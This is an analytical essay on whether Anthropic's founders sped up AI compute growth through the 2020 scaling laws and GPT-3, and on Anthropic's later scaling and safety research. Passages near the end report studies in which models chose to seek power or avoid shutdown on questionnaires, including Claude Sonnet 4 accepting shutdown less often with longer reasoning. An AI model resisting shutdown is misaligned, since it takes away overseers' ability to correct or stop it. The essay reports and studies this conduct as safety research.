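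| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.2-fold |

The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, which used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Developers don't always disclose enough information to estimate how much compute they used, however.

Growth was slowest in the two years just after GPT-3, when the founders' influence should have been freshest. OpenAI's rivals may have needed time to react, or GPT-3 may have been so far ahead that they first had to catch up. Either way, GPT-3 doesn't seem to have set off an immediate race for computing power in 2020.

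### Could anyone see a gain of six months?

Compute that grows fivefold a year grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, in six months. If the founders' work brought every later model forward by six months, the later part of the line on a logarithmic chart would be higher by that factor, but its slope would be the same.

Individual models miss the line by much more than that. The errors that Epoch AI reports imply that a typical notable model is about 60 times above or below the trend, and a typical frontier model about five times. (This assumes that it measured the errors in powers of ten, which fits the spread of the data.)

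A large sample averages out some of the scatter. With 80 frontier models spread evenly over time, half before the change and half after, the estimated jump would have a standard error of 4 × 0.71/√80, or about 0.32 powers of ten. Here 0.71 is a model's typical distance from the trend, and the factor of 4 allows for estimating the slope from the same points. A six-month gain is 0.35 powers of ten, only slightly more than one standard error. A jump would have to be about 0.64, which is two standard errors or about eleven months of growth, to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

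The compute estimates also contain errors. When developers disclose too little about their training, Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, as much as the field's training compute grows in six months. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one list and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in another, a difference of about nine months' growth.

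Some revisions are far larger. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017. By that estimate, the record for training compute had hardly grown in two and a half years. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 300 times lower than the older comparison implies and far below the record.

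The field might also have gained the extra six months gradually. Spread over five years, that gain would have raised an underlying growth rate of 5.0 to 5.9, still within Epoch's range of four to six.

Extrapolating the pre-GPT-3 trend doesn't help much either. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 3.2-fold a year gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the date of GPT-4, and 6.9-fold a year gives about 7 × 10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated compute is between these two projections, but they are about 16 months of growth apart.

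A steady line also doesn't show that growth would have continued without the founders. Compute grew because people kept paying for it, and several informed observers had expected the spending to reach a limit. If the scaling laws and GPT-3 persuaded companies to keep spending when they would otherwise have stopped, the line would still be straight. So the data can provide evidence against a sudden jump of several years, but they can't distinguish a gain of six months from no gain.

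### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

Part of the growth would have happened anyway, because chips get cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The product of these two rates, about 5.2-fold a year, matches the trend in compute.

A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore have increased its training compute only about 1.5-fold a year, about the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for the decades before 2010. At that rate, GPT-3's budget would not have paid for GPT-4's compute until about the end of 2030. This estimate is rough because it applies the recent fall in prices to the whole period, but it shows that falling prices can't explain most of the growth and that companies also had to decide to spend more.

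The sharpest change in the hardware figures came after ChatGPT. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and connects this with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that figure has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The surge came three years after the scaling laws were published and two years after the founders left OpenAI.

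Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power and can still take a larger share, so training compute at the frontier can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while. It also writes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. In 2020, by Andy Jones's figures, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on capital investment of all kinds. Spending on this scale is hard to attribute to a paper that nearly everyone with a large budget had been able to read since January 2020.

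### The case that someone else would have done it

Some evidence supports the argument that computing power would have grown as fast without Anthropic's founders. Other researchers had already found that error falls predictably with scale. Chips were getting cheaper, so each year more laboratories could have afforded to train a model like GPT-3. And several companies already had the money, the engineers and the machines.

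The last part is easy to support. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $12 million for training AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so DeepMind had probably spent more on a program that plays StarCraft than OpenAI spent on its final training run. Four other companies had also trained large language models in the nine months before GPT-3. The table takes their compute from Epoch AI's list and asks when each would have matched GPT-3 if its compute had then grown fivefold a year:

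| Model | Developer | Published | Share of GPT-3's compute | Would match GPT-3 in | Delay after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 35% | September 2020 | 4 months |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11% | March 2021 | 10 months |
| Megatron-BERT | Nvidia | September 2019 | 7% | May 2021 | 11 months |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Facebook | November 2019 | 7% | July 2021 | 13 months |
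| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 5% | December 2021 | 19 months |

This calculation is partly circular, because the fivefold rate comes mostly from the years after GPT-3, when OpenAI's example may have led the other companies to scale faster. At the 3.2-fold rate for notable models before June 2020, the delay would be 7 months for Google, starting from Meena, and 27 months for Microsoft. The calculation also assumes that each company wanted a larger model, which opponents of the inevitability argument deny.

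Karen Hao is the most important of those who doubt that computing power would have grown as fast anyway. She thinks spending on scaling without reserve took OpenAI's particular mixture of billionaire backing, unusual ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money, because nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, spent that way until after ChatGPT. Google's example supports her. The company had the means, but Jeff Dean, a respected insider, failed to win its leaders over to scaling after GPT-3.

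The safety critic goes further and argues that no other company was prepared to train transformers on so much text, which is hard to reconcile with Google's Meena. His better argument is that OpenAI had expensive staff and several unprofitable projects, and Microsoft might not have invested its first billion dollars if OpenAI had scaled its language models more slowly. But Microsoft's senior executives other than Gates already supported the investment.

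Hao and the people who think GPT-3 was inevitable could both be right. Without GPT-3, another laboratory might still have trained a model of that size by 2021, and the evidence for this is fairly good, since DeepMind trained a larger one in late 2020. But companies might still have waited for a popular product before spending tens of billions of dollars. It is much harder to argue that this spending would have come at the same time, because that depends on who would have released something like ChatGPT, and when.

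### Four versions of a world without their work

Suppose first that the founders had never worked out the equations, but OpenAI had still trained GPT-3. This is plausible, because Dario Amodei proposed using ten thousand chips while his colleagues were still working on the scaling laws. The project might have met more resistance, or the model might have been smaller. Other laboratories would not have had the scaling laws paper, but few of them seem to have acted on it before they saw GPT-3, and they would still have had the 2019 equation for model size and data. No published estimate isolates this case, but the delay would probably have been short, perhaps a few months at most.

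If the paper had been published but GPT-3 had never been built, DeepMind might well have trained Gopher anyway, though perhaps later, because it had already started to scale up. One of the researchers Ben Cottier consulted guessed that GPT-3 had led other laboratories to scale up about a year early, which is within the range of delays in the table. A popular product might have been delayed longer than a comparable model, since DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year and Google held back LaMDA, while OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3. A one-year delay in the model could therefore have become two or more years for the public and for investors waiting for evidence of demand.

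Cottier roughly estimates that other developers would have lost about six months if OpenAI had done the same work but published neither the equations nor GPT-3. Secrecy would have slowed rivals more than OpenAI, which could still have trained GPT-4 on the same schedule. The record for training compute might then look the same as it does now, even with fewer developers competing. The secret would also have been hard to keep, because Geoffrey Irving had already taken the case for scaling to DeepMind, and anyone who used a commercial API could have seen what GPT-3 could do.

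The largest estimate comes from the safety critic, who guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have come at least a few years later. He relies on Hao's account of how reluctant other companies were. Growth of fivefold a year for three years is a factor of 125, and a sudden jump of that size should be visible among frontier models, but there isn't one around 2020. He could still be right about the product, or about a slowdown that OpenAI prevented.

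But removing OpenAI from the story removes far more than the founders' work, including the work of Sutskever, Radford and Altman, the agreement with Microsoft and the decision to release ChatGPT. The guess also depends on what the founders would have done instead. Olah had come to OpenAI from Google Brain and Brown had also worked at Google, so some of them might well have pressed for larger models at a company that already had more computing power than OpenAI.

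## What has Anthropic published about scaling since 2021?

Since 2021, Anthropic's published work on scaling has been mostly about safety. A competitor could learn from it that larger models make better assistants, how much repeated training text harms a model, and how to estimate rare failures before release. DeepMind and other rivals have updated the founders' 2020 rule for dividing a training budget between model size and the amount of training text, but these studies don't. Anthropic's stated policy, still on its website in July 2026, is generally not to publish research that makes models more capable.

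### The publication policy

Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research makes models better at any task, for example by making language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science checks how well those methods work. The policy against publishing applies only to capabilities research, and would probably have covered the 2020 scaling laws, which laboratories could use to get a lower loss from the same compute.

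However, safety research and commercial work overlap, because a method that makes an assistant more helpful usually makes it easier to sell. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, as safety research, but acknowledges that it also has economic value.

The company also says it tries to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, even when it publishes nothing. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, saying the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Rivals reacted more to products than to published research, so holding Claude back, though only for about a year, may have done more to avoid a race than withholding any paper.

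In July 2026, the page with the policy also linked to the announcement of Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic had not withdrawn the policy. But an old post that stays online is weak evidence of what a company does now. Better evidence comes from 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied the inside of Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They did not disclose the model's size, "for both safety and competitive reasons", and referred readers to the 2023 post. Secrecy about scaling is also good for business, so it is hard to tell how much of the secrecy comes from concern about a race.

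### Evidence that larger models pay

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless, and compared how well they worked at different model sizes. They trained seven transformers, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens each. Three of the researchers had also worked on the 2020 laws: Kaplan, who conceived and led the project, McCandlish, who led the pre-training, and Brown, who led the engineering.

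The simplest method was a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers gave the models about 200 pairs of answers and measured how often each model favoured the better one. Larger models did better, and scores rose faster with size when the prompt was used. Without the prompt, toxicity also grew with model size. The prompt reduced it, most of all in the largest models, at least when the text they had to continue was already toxic.

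The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. This result was commercially useful because it suggested that a company could make a large model behave better without making it less capable.

Customers might not notice every increase in size, though. In about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons, crowd workers' ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues blamed the test, because the workers had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly. They may well be right, but many ordinary users are also in a hurry and might miss the difference too.

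The team also compared imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with preference modelling, which trains it to give the better of two answers a higher score. On three tasks where answers range from poor to excellent, such as writing summaries, preference modelling did much better, and its advantage often grew with model size. It made little difference on six tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as judging whether code passes its tests.

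Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers first trained the preference models on public judgements, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit. This helped most when there was little data for the final task. A competitor could use the method to build a better assistant for less money.

Askell and colleagues admit that their scaling comparisons "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety". They published the comparisons anyway because they thought making AI systems safer depends on understanding how those systems work. The critics' objection to the 2020 paper also applies here, but less strongly, because GPT-3 had already shown what a larger model could do.

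In the 2023 post that includes its publication policy, Anthropic argued that more compute makes models more capable. It estimated that GPT-3 used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2 and that the best models of 2023 used roughly 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further thousandfold increase over the next five years, which many at the company felt could bring human-level performance on most tasks. That is about fourfold growth a year, close to the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2018.

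Investors could read this as a reason to buy computing power. But it gave rival engineers no new method, and Anthropic pointed out that the facts behind it were "available to anyone".

### How often to repeat training text

Good text is scarce, so developers often train a model on their best sources several times. Large collections also contain unnoticed duplicates. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured how much this repetition harms a model. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90% of those tokens appeared only once, and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

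Repeating a sample of the training data a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny sample a very large number of times, but intermediate amounts of repetition did severe damage. Repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to about that of a model half its size.

A simple calculation suggests why. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2, and text that a model has memorised perfectly has a loss of zero. If the larger model uses half its effective size to memorise the repeated tenth of its training text, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Memorising therefore lowers the training loss, even though the model becomes worse at predicting everything else. The model can't memorise a large sample that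 appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny one takes up little room.

Repeated data starts to harm larger models after fewer repetitions. Hernandez and colleagues fitted power laws to the edges of the harmful range, which put it at roughly 40 to 1,800 repetitions for a model with 800 million parameters and 2 to 120 for one as large as GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on its WebText2 pages about three times, which is just inside the range. But the GPT-3 range is extrapolated from much smaller models and assumes 100 billion training tokens. The researchers expected less damage in practice, because developers train large models on more text.

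Repeated training data particularly harmed models' ability to copy text. The researchers tested copying on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training tokens came from data repeated at the most harmful frequency, models copied about as well as normal models a third of their size, although their overall loss implied a reduction in effective size of at most 15%. The team traced part of the problem to damaged induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next.

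Competitors can apply this directly when deciding how to use compute. An 800-million-parameter model that performs like one half its size has wasted about half its training compute. To prevent this, developers can remove duplicates, limit how often the best sources appear, and check whether the loss on repeated text is approaching zero. The link with induction heads makes the paper part of Anthropic's safety research, but its findings also help developers train models more efficiently, which counts as capabilities work under Anthropic's definition.

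Later work supports the finding about size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla equation. In this version, repeated tokens still help the model learn, but they also cause overfitting, and the penalty grows faster than the ratio of model size to unique text. Its experiments repeated the whole dataset instead of a small part of it, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

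### No new rule for pre-training

Anthropic's two studies of language-model training from 2021 and 2022 give no rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. Their main experiments couldn't have produced one because, within each study, every model trained on the same amount of text. Hernandez and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2022 study but give no estimate of their own.

The 2021 study does reveal one choice. Its largest model used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 38% of GPT-3's compute. The table compares the way Anthropic spent that compute with two published rules:

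| Way to spend 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' 2020 rule | 150 to 260 billion | 80 to 130 billion |
| Anthropic's largest model in the 2021 study | 52 billion | 400 billion |
| 20 tokens per parameter, from DeepMind's 2022 work | 32 billion | 630 billion |

Several months before DeepMind published its correction, Anthropic had therefore trained a model that was much closer to the new rule than to its founders' rule. Its researchers may have already found the error. They may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, or have used the same amount of text for every model size to make the comparison fair. A rival who noticed the numbers would have had a hint of the new rule but wouldn't have known why Anthropic chose them.

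Other companies have published much more on this question. DeepMind published estimates in 2022 and DeepSeek did so in 2024. Meta also explained in 2024 how it had used a fitted scaling law to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Anthropic may have a better rule that it hasn't published. If its rule is only similar, keeping it private makes little difference to the race, because rivals can read the other companies' papers.

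### Dividing compute for a feature-finding network

Anthropic did publish scaling laws for a tool that researchers use to inspect language models. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. One feature, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text and in pictures. During training, the autoencoder tries to minimise

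loss = squared reconstruction error + 5 × total feature activity

The first term penalises an inaccurate description. The second keeps most features switched off, which makes the description easier to interpret.

The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. The researchers therefore had to divide a compute budget between the two, much as one divides a language model's budget between parameters and tokens. They tried many combinations and found that loss fell roughly as a power law in compute when they used the best combination at each budget. As the budget grew, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to decide how long to train their largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features.

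The scaling law was less useful for predicting how many working features a larger compute budget would produce. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 35% of the features never activated in an autoencoder with 4 million features, compared with 65% in the one with 34 million. Increasing the number of features eightfold therefore produced only a little over four times as many working ones.

A competitor could use the results to plan its own interpretability research, but would learn almost nothing from them about how to train a stronger language model. The team also left the units off some of its charts. Of these studies, this one follows the policy most closely, because it applies the founders' method to safety research and withholds details of the commercial model.

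### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Kaplan co-authored, used a scaling law to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in tests before a model's release. A company might test a model on a few thousand requests, and the model might then answer billions after release. A failure that happens once in a million requests would probably not appear in the tests but would happen thousands of times afterwards.

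For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give a particular kind of bad answer. They then looked at how the highest probability rose as they considered more requests. If p is the highest probability to expect among n requests, the relationship is

−ln p = k / n^b

where k and b come from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a drop of a sixth. If it falls by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 will have about a 1-in-3,000 chance. The developer can make this forecast even if every answer in the test was safe.

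The team tried the method on requests for help with 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. They also used it to forecast when a model would choose to seek power or avoid a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts had small errors, but a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it does when it can act freely.

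This study is grouped with the forecasts of harm because it predicts what a finished model will do wrong, not how more training compute would improve it. It also includes some advice on allocating compute for safety tests. Its forecasts of whether a cheap or an expensive model would be better for generating attacks were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the most common choice. When the difference in results was large, they were correct 79% of the time.

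A rival could use the forecasts to fix a model before release, or to decide that the model is safe enough to release sooner, so even research on failures might speed up deployment. But the method assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. People who want dangerous information change their questions when the first ones fail, which makes a reassuring forecast less reliable.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

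In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. The work came largely from the Anthropic Fellows Program, and none of the founders is an author.

In one test, models had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a question that also included irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions in the question, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest.

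Another test asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but when Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied more on sleep and stress, which were weaker predictors. Adding a few examples of real students with their grades largely solved the problem. The researchers designed or chose these tests to expose failures, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so the results don't show that extra reasoning is usually wasteful.

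They also asked whether the models objected to being turned off. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while for OpenAI's o3 it rose from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy. These are only questionnaire answers, and Claude's longer ones often questioned whether the preference was genuine.

The study can help competitors decide how to use compute, since it identifies tasks on which longer reasoning can cost more and give worse answers. It is also a warning that safety tests with short reasoning may miss problems that appear with long reasoning. It gives nobody a reason to buy more compute and could lead a company to use less.

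### Inconsistent errors in larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a related question about failure. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If its wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, its behaviour looks more like a series of accidents. The researchers measured the balance by splitting the error into two parts:

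error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, so half its error is inconsistent. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10, its total error is much lower, but two-thirds of it is inconsistent.

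The researchers ran each question at least 30 times on most tests, which included science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became. This happened even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small transformers trained to imitate a mathematical optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew.

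These results are mainly forecasts of how models will fail, but a competitor could also take some practical advice from them. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. Each extra answer uses more compute, and the method works poorly for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their main tests had known right answers and, in their view, no serious mistake in the goal. They acknowledge that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, consistent errors could become the larger problem as the model improves.

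## Why did the founders scale and publish, and do their reasons hold?

The founders and their colleagues argued that safety research needs capable models, that a lead gives developers time to be cautious, and that waiting could make later progress dangerously sudden. They have also argued that the public should know what is coming. The case for studying capable models holds up best, although GPT-3 was too weak for some of the research meant to justify it. The plan to hold the model back failed within weeks, and no government is known to have used the scaling forecast in 2020. In 2026 Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down and conceded that leading "also accelerates the field", but he leaves out GPT-3 and the scaling laws when he explains his own choices.

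These reasons come from different people and different times. Hao reports the first two as Amodei's own views in 2019. Paul Christiano, a colleague at OpenAI, describes the worry about sudden progress. The argument for openness comes mostly from what Anthropic and its founders wrote later.

### Safety research needs capable models

In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted a language model people could "give feedback on and interact with", capable enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

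Anthropic later turned this into a general argument. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. Researchers also need to know how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models are dangerous, the only convincing evidence will probably come from the models themselves.

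OpenAI's experience supports this only partly. One of its safety teams began fine-tuning language models in 2018 and finished its first project on human preferences in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. So the models of the time were good enough for developing the training method, though they couldn't hold a serious conversation about values.

More ambitious methods needed much larger models than their inventors had expected. Christiano, who took over that team, had expected debate, and the related idea of breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, to start working on Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), he says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Outsiders put Curie at roughly 7 billion parameters, so he would have needed a model about four times the size of GPT-3.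 He now thinks the best argument against the value of his early work is that he could have waited for others to build such models and meanwhile studied methods that suit smaller ones.

Amodei has since strengthened this objection himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment problems to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. GPT-3 was even weaker, so if he is right about 2023, safety research can't have been a good reason to hurry to build it in 2020. He could answer that researchers have to build weaker models before they can build stronger ones. That is a reason to build the weaker models at some point, but not to hurry, and OpenAI's more cautious researchers, who wanted to scale gradually, would probably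 have agreed with it.

The safety research also helped produce a commercial product. One commenter in the same discussion credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and estimates that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replies that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He guesses that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the commenter estimates 8 to 16 weeks. Neither has much evidence for these numbers. The commenter also guesses that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment more than ChatGPT did. If so, the founders played a larger part than the reactions of rival executives suggest.

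Christiano thinks the strongest case that people like him did harm is that people who cared about safety helped to train large language models at all. That concession, which has little to do with RLHF, matters more here than any of the estimates.

### A lead buys time if the company uses it

Amodei agreed that a larger model could make the dangers of GPT-2 worse. According to Hao, he concluded that OpenAI should build one as fast as possible but not release it immediately, because a careless rival would otherwise build one first and release it without taking the time to make it safe.

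Suppose a laboratory is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If it keeps its model secret, it has a year for safety work before anyone else has a comparable one. If announcing the model speeds the rival up by six months, which is Ben Cottier's rough estimate for GPT-3, the laboratory loses half of that time. If it also starts selling the model, it exposes the public to any risks that the safety work was supposed to remove before release.

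OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of the paper's publication. According to Hao, Amodei and others complained to individual board members that Altman had treated the model's deployment as already decided while letting people who disagreed believe they had a say.

This shows that Amodei didn't want the quick release, but his plan was still flawed because it depended on the restraint of people he didn't control. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars before the training run, and OpenAI needed money for expensive staff and computers, so he should probably have expected pressure to sell the result. The safety critic adds that OpenAI's researchers belonged to a community that routinely publishes its work. Even when Clark held back GPT-2 for about nine months, Connor Leahy, an outsider, could use OpenAI's published descriptions to train his own version.

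Publishing the scaling laws is even harder to justify on these grounds, because a laboratory that wants a long lead has an obvious reason not to reveal its research direction to its rivals.

Anthropic later had the control that Amodei had lacked at OpenAI, and it held back the first Claude for a time. That shows the plan was feasible for a company whose leaders believed in it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, so holding back one model didn't prevent another company from starting a race.

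### Scaling early to avoid a hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software. One such system could then quickly become many. The same worry applies to training. If nobody scales up for years while chips get cheaper, the first company to try could make an enormous jump, and neither researchers nor governments would have experience with the models in between.

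Christiano says this was a fairly common motivation at OpenAI in its early days. In hindsight he thinks the effect was real, and he guesses that the more gradual approach it brought was worth more than all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly in the late 2010s. Nobody has measured either the benefit or the lost work.

Altman made a similar argument in 2023, when he wrote that starting early and then progressing slowly seemed safest. Clark was among those who reviewed his draft, so at least one of Anthropic's founders knew the argument, though he may not have agreed with it.

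The main objection, made by the safety critic, is that using more chips increases demand for them, which leads manufacturers to make more. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production. Altman later sought huge investments in new chip factories. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says this showed that his overhang argument was only an excuse. That may be fair to Altman, but the argument could still be sound even if he was insincere in making it.

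*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, makes the opposite economic argument. If laboratories stopped large training runs, they would buy fewer chips. Investment in chip design, factories, research and tools would also fall, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't make up all the lost progress as soon as a pause ended.

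The post also explains when an overhang would do real harm. Suppose researchers would normally have two years to study strong models before dangerous ones arrived, but after a three-year pause, progress is so fast that they have only six months. They have gained time overall but lost 18 months with strong models, when their research is most useful. If catching up still takes two years, they lose none of that time. The post's author thinks a very fast catch-up is unlikely.

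One reader disagreed and calculated that a training run after a three-year pause could effectively be 32,000 times larger. He multiplied a 64-fold gain from better chips by a 64-fold gain from better algorithms, and then by eight for bigger budgets. His figure for chips is far too high. At Epoch AI's rate of about 1.49-fold a year, chips would improve 3.3-fold in three years, which cuts his total to about 1,700. Other readers made the better point that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs, so most research and most of the demand for chips would continue.

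The evidence since 2020 favours the critics on supply, because sales of AI chips surged after ChatGPT. But an early start can use up spare capacity in the short run, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

The overhang is also an awkward defence of the founders because training GPT-3 hardly touched it. Andy Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed about 1% of the chips Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. It could have made a real difference to the overhang only by leading other companies to scale up sooner, which is what critics blame it for. The founders can't easily claim both that they changed little, because others were about to do the same thing, and that they made progress safer by starting it early. Some of their defenders see this and accept that GPT-3 sped up the field. One of them, replying to the safety critic, says that the sooner it came out, the better.

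### Who used the forecast?

The argument for openness is that governments and the public can't prepare for something they don't know about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that sharing detailed analyses of risks improves society's oversight of AI, and he describes this as part of the thinking that led to Anthropic. This is a good argument for publishing warnings, but the January 2020 paper was written for people who train neural networks and explains how to divide a compute budget.

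In principle, many people could have used the paper's forecast in 2020. A science ministry might have foreseen that universities would soon be unable to afford leading models. A regulator could have asked the largest laboratories how much compute they planned to buy, and safety researchers could have moved to language models earlier. But all of them would have had to work out for themselves what a lower loss meant for a model's abilities.

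The people known to have used the scaling laws were mostly building AI models. OpenAI used them to plan GPT-3, and the founders used them to judge how soon they had to leave if they wanted to compete. Gwern and Jones, who wrote publicly about where scaling might lead, were responding mainly to GPT-3. Forecasters also had the equations but still underestimated progress on the MMLU exam questions. Kaplan explained the laws to US senators in December 2023, almost four years after publishing them and a year after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to the subject.

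A public warning may take time to work. The paper gave later researchers a common way to discuss growth in compute, which governments could draw on once they became interested. But it did little for governments in 2020, when rival laboratories could already use it.

### How a finding helps rivals without giving them a recipe

The safety critic complains that the scaling-laws paper drew people's attention, including competitors', to the idea of scaling faster, though he says it was not an "infohazard", a term for information that is dangerous to spread. He compares the paper to research on increasing the rate of fission reactions, which was also scientifically interesting.

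Attention matters because research is largely a search. Suppose the head of a laboratory has five proposals for a large project and enough chips to try one every six months. Only one will work, and she has no idea which. On average she will need three attempts, or 18 months. If a rival then publishes evidence that one of the five, a larger language model, works, she can try it first and finish in six months. She saves a year on average, even though the rival has told her nothing about how to build the model.

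No real laboratory is that ignorant, so the saving is smaller. Researchers at Google and DeepMind already had reasons to think scale would help. The attention also has to come from someone who controls a budget, and executives at Google and Meta were slow to act even after their own researchers had noticed GPT-3.

Cottier's estimates still suggest that knowing what works can save more time than having instructions, since GPT-3's success saved DeepMind and Google months and its published settings saved EleutherAI only weeks. The comparison is loose, because rich laboratories and a group of volunteers face different obstacles.

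The critic is slightly too generous to the January 2020 paper, which did contain part of a recipe, a rule for choosing a model's size that turned out to be wrong. The finding that loss falls smoothly with scale was correct and easy to remember, and an executive could have understood it from one chart.

### Measuring without publishing

The founders could have done the scaling research and kept the results inside OpenAI. Anthropic has since adopted roughly this policy for research that makes models more capable, so they are unlikely to have found the idea unthinkable.

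They could also have warned governments without publishing exponents or explaining how to divide a budget. They needed to say only that language models were improving predictably, that spending would probably rise and that nobody could foresee which abilities would appear. A private briefing or a delayed paper would have been enough, though rivals would still have learned where to look from a public warning without the equations, and sceptics couldn't have checked it.

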